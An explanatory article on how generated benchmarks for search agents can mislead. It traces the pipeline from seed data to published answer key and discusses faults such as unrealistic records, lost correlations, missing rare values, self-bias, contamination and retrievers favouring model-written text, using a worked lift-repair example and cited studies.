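# Risks of building search-agent benchmarks with language-model agents

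## Search agents, their benchmarks and why agents are used to build them

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using tools. It sends queries to a search engine, reads some of the results, and uses them to choose its next query. Researchers call this agentic search and measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with stored answers. An agent's score is how often it answers correctly. People used to write the questions and answers themselves, and many still do, but developers increasingly give the job to other language-model agents, which expand a small amount of real material (the seed data) into large numbers of records, documents, questions and answers. This saves a lot of work and is sometimes the only way to get a test at all. But an agent's score on such a test may differ from its success on real tasks, and the score alone isn't enough to detect the difference.

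### How a search agent reaches an answer

Older systems that combine a language model with search retrieve only once. They send the user's question to a search engine and pass the results to the model, which writes a reply. A search agent works in a loop. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent with three possible actions: search, which returns summaries of results; visit, which extracts the content of one page; and answer, which ends the session. *AgentIR* (2026) describes the loop formally. At each turn, the model produces reasoning τ and an action *a* based on everything that has happened so far, then receives a result *o*. The whole record, τ₁, a₁, o₁, τ₂, a₂, o₂ and so on up to the final answer, is the agent's trajectory.

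In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues trace one question clue by clue. The task is to name a research publication from before June 2023 that touches on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three co-authors, one of whom taught in West Bengal as an assistant professor and another of whom has a doctorate. An agent might begin by searching for the three themes together and get many results about food history. Guessing that the subject is a particular food, it tries rice, then fermented drinks, then bread. The last search turns up *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*, dated 17 May 2023, with an abstract about bread, history and ritual. To check this candidate, the agent visits a staff page at the Haldia Institute of Technology, which lists one co-author as an assistant professor at an address in West Bengal, and then a research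 profile that lists another co-author's PhD from Dublin. Every clue fits, so it answers. The wrong turns are imaginary, but the three pages are the evidence that Chen and colleagues collected for the question.

The question is hard largely because the word "bread" does not appear in it. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes such questions as hard to answer by matching words directly. The agent has to reformulate its queries many times and throw out candidates that satisfy only some of the conditions.

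### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for search agents consists of questions, an answer key, a place to search and a marking rule. The bread question comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that OpenAI released in 2025. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), built at ByteDance, has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and the answer to each is a table. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with date, city and venue. The table in the answer key has 533 rows, and the task is difficult because an agent must find all of them, though no single row is hard to find.

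In both benchmarks, agents search the live web. Chen and colleagues object to this because pages appear and disappear and search companies do not disclose how they rank results, so two teams who run the same benchmark a few months apart may not be running the same test. They instead built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for the 830 BrowseComp questions whose evidence they could verify. With the documents held constant, they found that a better search engine could more than double an agent's accuracy, so a score reflects both the agent and its search tool.

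Agents can also search sources other than the web. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) has agents look for answers in the business software of a fictional company. *SynthCorp* (2026) describes a similar setting, in which an agent has tools to list, search and read tables and documents, and to run database queries.

Search-agent benchmarks mark answers in different ways. For BrowseComp questions, a language model compares only the agent's final answer with the answer key. Wong and colleagues count a WideSearch task as a success only if the whole table matches, but they also report separate scores that give partial credit for correct rows and cells. An agent that finds 532 of the 533 concerts therefore fails the task but earns nearly full marks on the partial-credit scores. Gruenbaum and colleagues use ordinary code to compare numbers, sets or ordered lists with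 the stored answer. The correct answer to some of their questions is that the information does not exist.

### What a score is meant to estimate

A search agent's benchmark score matters mainly as an estimate of how often the agent would succeed on the tasks people bring to it. In *New Report*, published in February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one figure without saying which they mean. Generalized accuracy is the more uncertain of the two, because other questions from the same universe could have given a different result.

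Suppose a public library's enquiry desk receives thousands of requests a year, many about opening hours, fewer about local history and occasionally one about patents. The proportions of these requests are a distribution. If the head librarian writes every request on a slip of paper and draws fifty slips at random, the fifty are a sample, and a new colleague's success on them is a fair guide to how the colleague would do over the year. Fifty requests from a single Monday morning are also a sample, but an unrepresentative one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives a real example of an unrepresentative sample. A calculator-free mathematics exam uses numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's success on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

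Adding more questions to a benchmark does not correct an unrepresentative mix of question types. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of simple look-ups and 20% of comparisons across many pages, and nine in ten real requests are look-ups. Its success rate on real requests is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind, it would score about 50%, and going from a hundred questions to ten thousand would only bring the score closer to 50%. This matters for generated benchmarks because a large number of questions is one of their main advantages.

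Suppose the head librarian has no box of slips and has to make up practice requests. Validity means that each request has a definite answer and that the answer sheet gives it. Fidelity is how closely the made-up requests resemble real ones in wording, subject and the proportion of each kind. Diversity is how much the requests differ from one another. Fifty rephrasings of a request for the bus timetable have almost no diversity, even if each one is valid and realistic.

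Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, apply these terms to synthetic data for testing agents that use tools. They point out that such data can look faithful but be unusable because the recorded steps do not accomplish the task. Improving one of these properties can also worsen another. A developer who deliberately adds rare and awkward requests to test a product makes the data more diverse but probably less faithful. Bean and colleagues use the broader term "construct validity" to mean how far a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. A benchmark can lack construct validity even if its answer key has no errors.

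### Hand-written, generated and mixed benchmarks

People built both BrowseComp and WideSearch. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that human "trainers" wrote the BrowseComp questions to be hard to solve and easy to check, and that the benchmark's makers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them. For WideSearch, Wong and colleagues started from real user queries. Annotators chose the promising ones, rewrote them until they were unambiguous, and compiled the answers by exhaustive search. The team then gave each question to models without search tools (a closed-book test) and discarded those that a model could answer completely from memory. They also dropped any task that an annotator had finished in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. Although WideSearch began with real queries, this rewriting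 and filtering favours well-defined requests that take long, laborious searching, so the benchmark is not a plain sample of what users ask.

At the other extreme, Gruenbaum and colleagues generate everything. Their program takes an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of software products and a random seed, and builds a company with staff, customers, sales, support tickets and recorded calls. The agent accesses the company's data through imitations of products such as Salesforce and Slack. Every entry is a synthetic record, meaning it has no real-world counterpart. Ordinary code does most of this work, and a language model only helps design certain internal databases and their questions. In other projects, models do more of the writing. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes a pipeline that turns each item of seed data into at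 most one BrowseComp-style question. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test for models that grade other agents' use of tools, produced 3,808 records from minimal seeds.

Many projects mix the two approaches. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, has a human-verified part and a synthetic part. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues start from an existing document collection and a few seeds, and have an agent write questions about the documents and a way to check the answers. They use the results to train agents, though the same method could produce a test. The possible faults depend on which parts are generated. If the documents are real web pages, only the questions and answers can be artificial, whereas if the documents describe a fictional company, the facts themselves can also be unlike those of a real one.

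Benchmark builders commonly used language models to generate items even before the current wave of agents. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that language models generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks, and that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size.

### Why developers generate benchmarks

The plainest reason to build benchmarks with agents is that building them by hand takes so much labour. Wong and colleagues had people work through 100 of the WideSearch tasks, which took an average of 2.33 hours and 44 web pages each. At that rate, one pass through all 200 tasks takes about 466 hours, and the answer keys also needed several annotators and repeated rounds of checking. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen, Ma and colleagues used more than 400 hours of student labour just to verify supporting documents for existing questions. *The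 Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, has no published controlled human baseline because one independent annotator per task would have cost roughly $5,000. *DeepWideSearch* (2025), another search benchmark, lists its heavy reliance on human annotation among its limitations. By contrast, Gruenbaum and colleagues can add a company to their benchmark by specifying an industry, a size and a seed, after which code recomputes every answer.

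Some test data cannot be bought. A firm that sells an agent for business software may want to test it on real support tickets and sales records, but these belong to its customers and are confidential. The demonstration accounts that software vendors provide are a poor substitute because, according to Gruenbaum and colleagues, they contain little data and no history. In other cases, too little real data exists. Wang and colleagues mention logs too sparse for thorough testing, especially before a product's release, when it has no ordinary users to generate them. This scarcity is a good reason to generate a test, but it also makes the test harder to trust, because the developer has little real data to compare it with.

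Benchmarks also need replacing once the best systems answer nearly every question, because the scores no longer separate those systems. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. BrowseComp became saturated within two years. In October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.1% on it, the highest score listed by LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores. Developers can use a generator, a model that writes questions, to produce a new set whenever they need one. They can then filter the set for difficulty with a solver, a model that attempts the questions while the benchmark is being built.

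The last and perhaps strongest reason is that generating the data makes the answer key more reliable. People make mistakes when they write answer keys. Chen, Ma and colleagues found a BrowseComp question about a book whose author supposedly later returned to acting, but the writer and the actor were two people with the same name. On the live web, no one can be certain that a long list is complete or that a fact is missing. Both are easy to check in the records of a generated company. Gruenbaum and colleagues compute each answer from the finished records, so the key includes every row that fits the question, even those that fit by accident. They can also include questions with no answer because they know what the records lack. This certainty applies only to the records themselves, and Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that whoever generates the data must also show that they are realistic.

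A generated test can give misleading results in four ways. Its records may be unrealistic. For example, if every customer in a fictional company files the same number of support tickets, it makes no sense to ask which one complains most. Its questions may be unrealistic, either because no user would ask them or because their mix differs from what users ask. Its items may have ambiguous wording or a wrong stored answer, or they may favor the model that wrote them (self-bias). Its answers may leak into a model's training data (training contamination) or onto web pages that the agent retrieves during the test (search-time contamination). Leaks raise scores, and self-bias raises one model's score relative to those of other models. Unrealistic records and questions can move a score in either direction, so a developer cannot correct for them by lowering every score a little.

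## How agents turn seed data into a benchmark

Most pipelines for generated benchmarks follow the same order. Developers choose seeds. Agents expand these into records or linked facts, write documents around them, compose questions and store the answers. Programs, models and sometimes people then filter out bad items, and the developers publish the rest. Some pipelines skip a step. For example, one that uses the real web doesn't need agents to write documents. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so a small mistake in a record can become a wrong answer in the key, where it is much harder to spot.

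Suppose a firm that repairs lifts wants to test a search agent on its service records but will release only one real ticket. According to the ticket, a building called Harbour House reported a faulty door sensor on 3 March 2025, a technician fitted part DS-20, and the job closed on 5 March. A language model has to generate everything else in the benchmark.

### Choosing the seeds

A seed can contain many facts or almost none. *AgentJudgeBench* starts from the names of business domains, such as contract management or energy-grid operations. RecordSynth, a pipeline described in *FABRIC* (Verma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), needs only a domain and a short use case. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the 621 questions in *InfoMosaic-Bench* from much richer material, including encyclopedia pages, a Chinese travel site and a registry of clinical trials. The questions are for agents that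 have web search and specialised tools, such as maps and financial databases.

Thakur, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the titles of Wikipedia pages as seeds for *ORBIT*. ORBIT is training data for search agents, not a benchmark, but a developer could build a benchmark with the same steps, and the team reports how many questions survived each one. They picked 15 subjects by hand, had OpenAI's Deep Research list at least 100 Wikipedia categories for each, and collected the titles of pages linked to those categories. A model therefore influenced the choice of seeds before any questions were written.

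The error to watch for here is a gap or skew in the seeds, because later steps rarely add what the seeds lack. In the benchmark by Du and colleagues, all 135 map questions are in Chinese and all 100 finance questions are in English, so if a model does worse on maps, the cause could be the subject or the language. The lift firm's seed has a more basic gap, because a single ticket about a door sensor contains no information about how often motors fail.

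### Expanding seeds into records

RecordSynth turns a domain name and a use case into a record, which is a complete test item, in eight steps. A model makes up all the particulars. It lists use cases for the domain, describes one of them as a workplace scenario, and lists the functions (software tools) that an agent would need. It then writes a rough program linking the functions and comes up with variations on the task. Next it writes a user's request, along with the input and output of each function. Finally, it gives every function a formal specification and writes out the whole task as an ordered list of function calls. This list, called the execution trace, can serve as the answer key.

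Verma and colleagues warn that early errors can lead to wrong reference answers, and the sample record they print contains several faults, including two in correctly formatted entries. A user asks why a contract with the supplier TechSolutions has been pending for four days, and the trace begins by fetching contract CT-9876. The user never gave that number, and none of the fifteen functions can find it from a supplier's name, so an agent that sensibly asked for it would depart from the trace. Later, a compliance report recommends adding an arbitration clause from "policy v3.1", but the only v3.1 in the record is a set of confidentiality clauses.

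The instructions given to the model can also introduce errors. RecordSynth's prompts include a worked example about sending IT incidents to the right support team, but the functions listed in that example are for sending approval requests to managers. The last two functions in the example escalate a late request and learn from feedback, and the last two in the contract record escalate a late review and learn from its outcome. This resemblance fits a risk that Verma and colleagues list themselves, that fixed templates encourage unnatural patterns, although one record is weak evidence.

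*AgentJudgeBench*, also from the software company ServiceNow, builds its 3,808 records in much the same way. Its developers had three reasons for not using logs of real work. They needed a reference trace known to be correct for every record. They wanted to control how many records had each of six workflow shapes and three difficulty levels, whereas the mix in logs depends on what work was done. They also wanted enough records from enough business domains to separate the effect of a workflow's shape from that of its subject. To use logs, they would have needed a company's private tool definitions, a system for replaying the work, and an independent way to certify each trace.

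These are good reasons for a study that compares workflow shapes, but they don't make the records realistic. The paper's limitations section lists "domain drift", meaning departure from real deployments, as an open concern, and an appendix adds that lack of access to real traces prevented a comparison. The paper also acknowledges that the records may under-represent non-English work. Another appendix, however, describes the mix of workflow shapes as an intentional reflection of real business workloads. Workflows in which several branches feed into one step make up 27.5% of the records, and loops only 5.9%. Without real traces, the developers could not test whether this mix matches real workloads, and the same appendix attributes the shortage of loops to how the pipeline writes its tasks.

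Du and colleagues take their facts from real sources instead. One model, the synthesizer, plans a scenario around the seed and requests information. Another, the executor, retrieves it using the tools for that field and returns it. Building a question took an average of 59.1 tool calls with the executor and 7.8 without it. The model does not have to invent a world, but errors can still enter if a tool returns bad data or a model misreports the results.

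The lift firm's generator does have to invent one. It produces the ten tickets below, one of which is the seed. Bold marks facts from the seed, and plain type marks facts the model made up.

| Ticket | Building | Fault | Part fitted | Reported (2025) | Closed (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Harbour House** | **door sensor** | **DS-20** | **3 March** | **5 March** |
| 2 | Mill Court | door sensor | DS-20 | 4 March | 10 March |
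| 3 | Station View | motor | M-7 | 5 March | 7 March |
| 4 | Park Tower | door sensor | DS-20 | 6 March | 10 March |
| 5 | Elm House | control panel | CP-3 | 7 March | 11 March |
| 6 | Harbour House | motor | M-7 | 10 March | 12 March |
| 7 | Canal Wharf | door sensor | DS-31 | 10 March | 17 March |
| 8 | Quay House | door sensor | DS-20 | 11 March | 17 March |
| 9 | Mill Court | control panel | CP-3 | 12 March | 14 March |
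| 10 | Station View | door sensor | DS-20 | 13 March | 19 March |

Five of the fifty facts are real. The generator reused the real part number in other rows but made up the repairs, and ticket 6 gives a real building a motor fault it never had. Six of the ten tickets are about door sensors because the seed was.

### Writing the documents

Agents often have to search through text as well as tables, so a generator may go on to write the notices, emails and policies that would surround the records. This step matters most for pipelines that generate whole companies or fictional worlds. The records go in, and the documents that come out have to agree with them. For the lift firm, the generator writes two short documents, with facts from the seed again in bold:

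- Recall notice: "On 24 March 2025 the manufacturer recalled all **DS-20 door sensors**."
- Contract list: "Mill Court, Park Tower and Quay House: we complete repairs within four days of the report."

The model made up the recall, its date, the contracts and the four-day promise. If it had mistakenly written DS-21 in the notice, the notice and the tickets would each have looked fine, and the mistake would have mattered only for questions that could only be answered using both.

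The contract record in *FABRIC* has a fault of this kind. The contract's full text is three headings joined by dots: service levels, payment terms and confidentiality. The next function is supposed to analyse this text, but it returns a clause about 30 days' notice and a liability cap of $250,000, neither of which appears there. An agent that read the document could not reproduce the stored output.

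### Composing the question and storing the answer

ORBIT turns a page title into a question and its answer in a single step. DeepSeek-V3.1 receives the title and one example, searches the web, and writes what Thakur and colleagues call an inverted question, one that is easy to check once the answer is known. For example, it wrote a question about the running time of a 2017 animated film set inside a smartphone's messaging app, with further clues about the director, main character, cast and studio. The film is *The Emoji Movie*, and the stored answer is 86 minutes. The team found that changing the example from prompt to prompt gave more varied answers. The model might otherwise have kept producing years and numbers.

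A model that already knows the answer can easily choose clues that fit it, but can overlook that they also fit something else. The lift firm's generator makes this mistake. From ticket 2, it writes: "Which building with a four-day repair promise waited longer than four days for a door sensor that the manufacturer later recalled?" An agent has to find the part number in the recall notice, get the names of three buildings from the contract list, and compare the dates on their tickets. The generator stores "Mill Court" as the answer because it waited six days. Park Tower waited exactly four days, so it doesn't qualify. But Quay House also waited six days for a DS-20, so an agent that names it is marked wrong despite being correct.

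An agent can answer the question without opening the seed, which is the one real ticket, because Harbour House has no four-day promise. A developer could truthfully say the benchmark was built from real data, although the answer depends entirely on made-up repairs and contracts.

Du and colleagues combine several tool results into one question and then revise it with feedback from a model that tries to solve it by web search. Since the clues are real measurements, they can go out of date, even though the stored answers may remain correct. One question asks for a landmark in the Chinese city of Dalian that is a walk of 31 minutes 59 seconds from a particular metro station. That figure comes from a route planner, and a change to its map or software could alter it. Another question describes a video partly by the number of likes on a comment.

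Giving partial credit also requires a stored answer for each clue, and these answers can be faulty too. One published question asks which man held the real authority for navigation on a two-ship voyage. One of its stored clues is only the name of a museum, Historic St. Mary's City, paired with the man's name, Richard Orchard. The final answer may be right, but it isn't clear what an agent would have to say about the museum to earn credit for that clue.

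### Checks by programs and checks by models

*AgentJudgeBench* uses programs to check each record against exact rules. The rules require that the record has all the necessary fields, that values have the right type and that the steps in the trace are consistent. Other rules test whether the request contains enough information for the function calls and whether it reads naturally. The pipeline regenerates any record that fails. No language model takes part in these checks, so records can't pass because a model favors text that resembles its own. However, a program can't measure naturalness directly and has to rely on a measurable substitute.

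The developers also had one person examine 120 of the hardest records, and this person agreed with the scoring program on 92.7% of the individual marks. The study tested whether the program marks models' answers as a human would. That has little bearing on whether the records resemble real work, though the paper offers the result as support for the whole pipeline. Nine of the 21 disagreements over the choice of tools involved an equivalent tool or a defensible extra step, which a person could accept but the program could not, because each record stores only one trace.

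For the lift question, a program could check all ten tickets against the three conditions (a promise of four days, a recalled part and a longer wait). It would return Mill Court and Quay House, so the developer would know that the question has two answers. The simplest fix is to change ticket 8 so that it closes on 14 March. This makes the answer key correct, but it means that another date has been chosen to fit the question.

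No such check is possible on the open web, so Thakur and colleagues rely mainly on models to check their questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote 44,100 question–answer pairs, then searched the web again and assessed whether each answer met every part of its question. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, used these assessments to remove poorly supported pairs, leaving 27,100.

In the external check, Qwen3-4B worked out its own answer from the web pages cited in the self-check and compared it with the stored answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then checked the pairs that did not match. A pair passed if either model confirmed it, and 19,790 pairs passed. The team used these models to reduce self-bias, but the evidence was not independent because DeepSeek-V3.1 had chosen all the pages. If those pages were wrong, or a page elsewhere supported another answer, the external check would probably miss the problem.

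The lift question would probably pass this check. A model given the question, the answer "Mill Court" and the source tickets would find that every condition holds. It would have to look for other buildings that fit to discover the problem. However, a model can detect problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. If the recall notice had been dated 1 February, a program that checks date formats would have accepted it, but a model might have flagged that the firm kept fitting the recalled part throughout March.

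Neither kind of check would show whether door sensors account for six in ten of the firm's repairs. A developer would need more real tickets to find out, and the firm released only one.

Filtering also removes good items and changes the mix of those that remain. Thakur and colleagues manually reviewed 400 to 500 rejected pairs, with ChatGPT's help, and found 210 good enough to restore. If those pairs were typical, the models had rejected many sound questions. The team had also generated equal numbers of questions for the 15 subjects, which would give each about 6.7% of the total. After filtering, science and technology made up 10% and puzzles 2.5%. The puzzles may have been harder for the models to verify, or they may have been worse questions. Either way, the final proportions are partly a result of the filter, and they would affect the average score in a benchmark.

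People can catch some of what programs and models miss, depending on what the developers ask them to judge. Du and colleagues used automatic filters to drop questions that had needed too few tool calls, had answers that did not follow from the tool results, or contained contradictory conditions. Human annotators then revised or discarded problem items from a sample. In a separate study of 120 questions, three graduate students rated the versions before and after these checks on a five-point scale. The rating for how well the clues fit the answers rose by 0.383, the largest gain. But the instructions told the raters to judge the quality of the item, not whether its claims were true of the world. A high rating therefore means that the clues and the answer agree, but whether they are true still depends on the tools that supplied them.

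### Publishing, and mixing real parts with generated ones

Users of a published benchmark inherit any faults the filters missed, and may no longer have the information needed to find them. Thakur and colleagues reduce this problem by releasing the cited web addresses and the results of their checks, so that others can repeat the verification. Publication also makes the answers available to models and search engines.

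Difficulty labels can also be wrong. *AgentJudgeBench* has easy, medium and hard versions of each request, and its pipeline creates the harder versions by making the wording vaguer. When the developers checked these rewrites, the verdict was unanimous for 93.9% of the medium-to-hard rewrites but only 58.1% of the easy-to-medium ones. Many "medium" requests are just paraphrases of the easy ones. The paper reports these figures and advises against treating medium as a true midpoint, but someone who downloads only the data will not see that advice.

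*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) is a mixed benchmark in which only the tasks are generated. It tests how well search methods find a suitable agent for a user's task in a large catalogue, not how well agents themselves search. The catalogue lists 9,759 real agents from OpenAI's GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and a third platform. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used the agents' documentation to write 2,952 specific requests and 259 broader task descriptions. To establish which agents were suitable, the team ran likely candidates on the tasks and had a model grade the results. On 500 of these runs, the model's pass-or-fail grades agreed with human judgement 96.67% of the time.

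This design avoids invented agents, but it makes the tasks resemble the catalogue. A request based on an agent's documentation may share its vocabulary, and it describes something that at least one agent is supposed to do. The team also discarded requests on which no candidate succeeded, although real users may want something that no available agent can do.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect with 200 queries from two existing benchmarks, one of expert exam questions and one of financial research. They call these queries realistic, although none come from logs of people looking for agents. Scores fell sharply from the generated requests to these queries. The scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when suitable agents appear near the top of the list. The keyword-matching method BM25 scored about 0.3 on the generated requests and below 0.05 on the queries from each existing benchmark. ToolRet,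 a method trained to find software tools, also scored about 0.3 on the generated requests but fell less, to 0.19 and 0.15.

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the lack of a guaranteed match in the catalogue, and conclude that generated requests preserve the relative order of the methods. The strongest methods did remain near the top, but the order of some others changed. BM25 clearly beat E5-Mistral, which compares meanings instead of words, on the generated requests, but lost to it on both outside sets. Shared vocabulary is a likely explanation, since BM25 matches keywords and gains most when a request repeats the words of the documentation.

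## How generated records differ from real ones

Each generated record can meet every rule in its specification while the set as a whole looks nothing like a real company's files. Most of the differences appear only across many records, so checking records one at a time will miss them.

### Fields that should go together

In real data, the value of one field often helps predict the value of another. Suppose a directory lists 1,000 real companies, of which 100 are shipping firms and 100 have their offices in a certain port. Because shipping firms tend to locate near ports, 80 of them are in that port. If a generator copies the two totals but chooses each company's sector and city independently, only about 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 companies will be shipping firms in that port.

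| Companies | Real directory | Generated directory |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping firms | 100 | 100 |
| In the port | 100 | 100 |
| Shipping firms in the port | 80 | about 10 |
| Shipping firms elsewhere | 20 | about 90 |

An agent that has to list the port's shipping firms has 10 to find in the generated directory, compared with 80 in the real one, so it is less likely to miss any. But a careless agent that ignores the city and lists all 100 shipping firms is less accurate on the generated directory, where only 10 of its answers are correct instead of 80.

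Lost correlations can also hide the fact that a question has several correct answers. If one company in ten was founded before 1950, regardless of sector or city, a question asking for the port's pre-1950 shipping firm would have about one answer in the generated directory but about eight in the real one.

Developers can test for unrelated fields without any real data. Gruenbaum and colleagues shuffle each column of a table separately, which keeps every total but removes any link between columns. They then train a classifier to tell the original rows from the shuffled ones. If it can't, the columns were unrelated to begin with. The test detects only whether some relationship exists, not whether it is realistic, so a directory that placed every shipping firm far from the port would pass.

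Even careful pipelines produce records that lack some of the relationships they were specified to have. *SynthCorp*, a Google platform that generates company data by simulating business events, used a language model to compare each event's program with its specification. The programs broke 12.7% of the specified relationships, in some cases because they filled related columns independently.

### Rare values

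The ten lift tickets contain only three kinds of fault. A real repair log would probably also contain rare ones, such as a flooded pit or a key dropped down the shaft. A rare value makes a search easier if the agent knows about it, since "flooded pit" might match one ticket in thousands, but an agent that doesn't know about it could overlook it when totalling repair costs by fault type. A log without rare values can't be used to test either case.

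In *TabQueryBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of database query on real tables and on synthetic versions of them. Across 49 datasets, the best of 11 generative models recovered only 40.7% of rare values, a result Gruenbaum and colleagues cite as about 40%. The models also did better on broad queries than on narrow ones, and search-agent questions tend to be narrow.

Those models learn from a full real table, including its rare values. The 40.7% therefore doesn't measure how well an agent would do with a single lift ticket as its seed, but there is little reason to expect the agent to do better.

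A developer who has real data can check directly for values missing from the synthetic data, but a lenient check can overlook them. *Beyond Marginals* (2026) proposes that at least half of the categories that each make up under 1% of the real data should appear in the synthetic data. However, the framework averages this measure with six others and sets a pass mark of 0.70 for the average, so a table with no rare categories could still pass by doing well on the other six.

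### Missing dirt

Real records contain duplicates, gaps, contradictions and stale entries. The lift firm might list one building as both "Mill Court" and "Mill Ct", so an agent that searches for the first name misses some of its repairs. A ticket without a closing date drops out of any comparison of waiting times. If the ticket and the invoice give different dates, the agent has to decide which to trust. Last year's contract list may include repairs that the firm no longer offers. These flaws make a search harder, so an agent's score on clean records will usually overstate how well it would do on real ones.

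In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) explain how the Era by Eon generator deliberately plants flaws in 3% of records. They give no source for that rate. The fictional company's customer database contains duplicates with typing errors, records that belong to departed staff and, for every customer, about ten prospects who never bought anything.

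In the company's internal databases, the generator keeps flaws out of the columns that link tables or determine an answer. This protects the answer key, but it also means an agent can safely ignore the flaws. In a real database, a question may depend on a misspelt field.

The messy data in *SynthCorp* comes from the events it simulates. When a coffee shop starts recording milk choices on day 3, the new column stays empty for earlier sales and a frozen copy of the old table remains. In a logistics company, a copy of the bank transactions stops updating on day 18. An agent can work out which table to use from evidence of these changes in the company's data and documents. On 64% of the benchmark's tasks, the documents or the glossary also contain an outdated version of a fact the agent needs.

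Generators also introduce some flaws by accident. In SynthCorp's six smaller companies, 3.6% of the operations in the event programs broke their specifications, mostly because a document gave figures, codes or column descriptions that contradicted the data. These contradictions also make a search harder, but unlike a frozen table, they have no business cause that an agent could discover.

### Repeated names and phrases

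A generator with a small stock of sentences soon repeats itself. For one very large fictional company, an early version of the Era by Eon generator built 74,167 turns of recorded conversation from 42 sentences, the most common of which appeared 2,936 times. An agent looking for the one call where a customer said a particular thing would get a long list of identical matches.

Generated names can make a search easier. A generator that runs out of surnames may continue with Dunn2 and Dunn3, so a single keyword search finds the right person. In a real company with three people called Dunn, the agent would have to work out which one the question meant.

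Gruenbaum and colleagues revised the generator so that each call has one subject and draws on more varied templates. The same company now has 19,794 distinct utterances, and the most common appears 631 times. The revision may have made the calls too tidy, since real sales calls wander. An agent can also judge a single-subject call from its first few lines. The team acknowledges that templates cannot match the variety and mistakes of human writing. Text that a language model writes freely also has recurring phrasing, which may favour the same model when it is tested.

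### Facts stated too plainly

SynthCorp's generated documents usually include database queries, which few managers would put in a memo about discounts. Fragments of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, appear in 93% of the documents, and 91% of the facts that agents need come with the exact name of a table, column or code. In the fictional bank, for example, the codebook defines "net deposit inflow" by listing the transaction codes to add, subtract and leave out, and an agent can copy most of that definition into a query.

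Generated documents can make a task easier because they contain the exact terms an agent is likely to search for and need little interpretation once it finds them. A real memo might contain only an instruction to ignore loans and interest, and the agent would have to find out how the database records each.

SynthCorp's tasks are more demanding in its larger companies. Across the benchmark, 63% of the tasks that depend on documents need only one. In a fictional retail chain with about 1,400 documents, half of the tasks need several documents, and a fifth of the facts appear only through examples or figures in reports.

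### Search engines that favour generated text

The search engine may also rank generated documents differently from human-written ones. Earlier research found that neural retrievers, which search by meaning, tend to rank passages written by language models above human-written passages with the same content. Researchers call this source bias. Two studies from 2026 confirm the effect but trace it to the retrievers' training.

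Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result with four retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with relevant passages. They found no consistent preference in retrievers that had not yet had this training. One of these, Contriever, favoured human text on both datasets before the training and model-written text on both afterwards.

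Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text on every dataset, and 61 of those 70 results were statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. Model-written passages are often shorter, but lengthening them did not remove the preference.

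Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers learn to favor model-written passages because they resemble the passages that annotators mark as relevant. Both tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of the collection. Fluency alone explains little of the preference. Its correlation with retrieval scores was no stronger than 0.033, and Xion and Nejdl found that a retriever-based measure of fluency agreed with relevance at close to chance level. The case that training causes the preference is strong, but it is still unclear which features of the text matter most. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference by choosing training examples more carefully, and also by removing part of the retriever's internal representation of each passage.

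A retriever's preference for generated text matters most in a benchmark that mixes generated documents with real ones. The retriever will rank the generated pages higher, which makes the test easier if those pages contain the answers and harder if they are decoys. In a fully generated collection, there are no human-written pages for them to outrank. Both studies measured rankings, so they don't show how much an agent's final score would change.

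### Era by Eon: one company behind every record

The Era by Eon benchmark, published in September 2026, tries to prevent many of these faults by generating the company before any of its files. The generator stores the whole company in a single data structure, called an entity graph, and each of the 66 imitated business products shows part of that graph. For example, a sales call appears with its transcript in the imitation of Gong, a call-recording product, and as an entry under the same customer in the imitation of Salesforce. The two records cannot conflict about who took part because both come from one stored event.

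To make the graph realistic, the generator follows 13 reference targets. Seven come from published industry statistics and operational experience, three specify only the shape of a distribution, and three are estimates for which the team found no source. For instance, about half of support tickets have normal priority and 8% are urgent. The generator also builds in correlations, so that larger customers raise more tickets and customers with unresolved urgent problems are less likely to renew.

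A scorecard rates how realistic the fictional companies are, and a separate detector checks for signs that records were generated, such as numbered names and evenly spaced timestamps. As Gruenbaum and colleagues revised the generator, the average realism score of 23 companies rose from 61.8 to 97.0 out of 100, and the share of records the detector flagged fell from 55.2% to zero.

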